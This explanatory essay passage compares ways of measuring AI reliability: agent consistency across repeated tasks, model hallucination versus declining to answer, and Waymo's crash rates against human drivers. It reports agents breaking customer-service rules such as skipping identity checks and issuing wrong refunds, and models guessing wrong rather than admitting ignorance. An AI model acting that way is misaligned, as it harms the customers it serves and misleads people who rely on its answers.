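Rabanser and colleagues ran this sort of test on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were in their results.

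They calculated consistency from the success rate on each task, averaging this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give a score of 0.36.

Every model had low consistency, and agents often failed to repeat tasks they could solve. The overall reliability score combined consistency, robustness to changes and how well the models' stated confidence matched their results. It rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

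The newest models, however, broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Most violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. The models' stated confidence also became more accurate on average, though on GAIA it got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of the overall score because averaging would hide the worst ones. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average score.

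The consistency score can make progress look slower than it is. An agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding four times out of five has become much more useful, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The study also used only two sets of tasks, and its newest models already have successors.

No people attempted the tasks, so the study can't show that agents are less reliable than people. Goldberg's clinicians were inconsistent too, and a tired employee may handle the same refund differently on Friday than on Monday. But the results show that a higher success rate is weak evidence of repeatable behavior. How much that matters depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when someone checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

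### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A pharmacist who doesn't know an answer can say so and look it up. Artificial Analysis measures how often models decline to answer instead of guessing wrong on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer.

In Artificial Analysis results from around September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Other models had the lowest hallucination rates: 1% for MiniCPM5-1B (a tiny model), 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B.

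The model that knows the most may not mislead people the least. In an invented example, one model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the other 35. Another answers 55 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the other 45. The first model gives 21 wrong answers, while the second gives four or five.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 65 | 21 | 14 |
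| Second model | 55 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

The first model has higher accuracy but gives almost five times as many wrong answers. It might also easily win a preference test, since in the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered ratings more than factual errors did.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to show that a model is reliable either, because a model that declined every question would make no wrong guesses but would be useless.

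Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether models guess more or less often than people would. People also bluff, especially when someone is paying them for an answer. A fair test would give people and models the same questions, the same option to decline and the same penalty for a wrong answer.

### Counting crashes per mile

Studies of driverless cars do have human baselines, and they measure failures directly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

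| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo counts a crash no matter who caused it or which vehicle the injured person was in.

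Researchers call the miles driven "exposure", meaning the number of opportunities to fail. Without mileage figures, they can't tell whether a rise in crashes only reflects more driving. Most other companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate comparable crash rates for them.

The human miles also have to be similar to the robotaxi's. Waymo compares surface streets only and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, and the figures contain almost no evidence about snow, because its cities get so little. For both human drivers and robotaxis, it counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each human crash once would nearly halve the human rate.

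Reporting differs too. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while drivers never tell the police about an estimated 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment explains little of the gap.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) also found a large reduction using a different method in *Rise of the machines*, an analysis from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read descriptions of the driverless crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

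The reduction in crash rate ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Austin showed no improvement, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few to conclude much from. The overall reduction is still about 67% if we weight each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there, so it isn't the result of Waymo driving mostly in safer cities.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the wider urban area and counted only crashes in police records, whereas Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets its cars use. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the benchmark in its own analysis and 76% below in theirs.

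Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries, because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless crashes across companies involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars don't explain Waymo's airbag results, since its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

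The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating that average is good evidence that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would prevent crashes, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate.

The evidence is weakest for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million. At that rate, they would average 1.1 in 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a rate above the human one.

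Waymo has now driven about twice that far, but says it still has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for people, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, so Waymo's total would have to be zero or one to be clearly lower. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, and a new version could have a flaw that did not show up in earlier miles.

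Even with these limits, the crash figures are much better evidence about reliability than a win rate, because researchers count a defined harm in actual use, divide it by exposure and compare the result with human drivers on similar streets. Counts of harms such as airbag deployments depend almost not at all on a judge's taste. But most of the people these cars met weren't trying to make them crash, so the figures are weaker evidence about how the cars would handle deliberate attacks like those on KataGo.

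### When a better average does mean fewer failures

A better average means fewer disasters if the whole range of a system's work improves. Suppose the quality of the pharmacist's answers follows a bell curve, with the worst one in 10,000 being ruinous. The AI's answers also follow a bell curve, and beat the pharmacist's 70% of the time. How often the AI's are ruinous then depends on how much they vary:

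| Spread of the AI's quality | AI's win rate | Ruinous AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the pharmacist's | 70% | About 1 in 245,000 |
| 1.64 times the pharmacist's | 70% | About 1 in 500 |

With the same win rate, an AI could be about 24 times as safe as the pharmacist or 20 times as dangerous. Real quality won't follow a bell curve exactly, especially among the rarest answers, but a company would still need to know how much quality varies from answer to answer.

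The average is a better guide to reliability when small and large failures have the same cause. A driver who notices hazards sooner should have fewer scrapes and fewer serious crashes, and Waymo's rates are lower for both. The chess models that outplayed their teachers also improved largely by avoiding occasional blunders, so their higher average reflected fewer serious failures against ordinary opponents.

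An AI's average performance is a poor guide to its risk of disastrous failures when those failures have a separate cause. KataGo could improve at every ordinary position and still lose its ring of stones. An AI pharmacist could learn to explain single drugs more clearly, and so win more comparisons, but still give equally dangerous answers when a customer asks about combining two.
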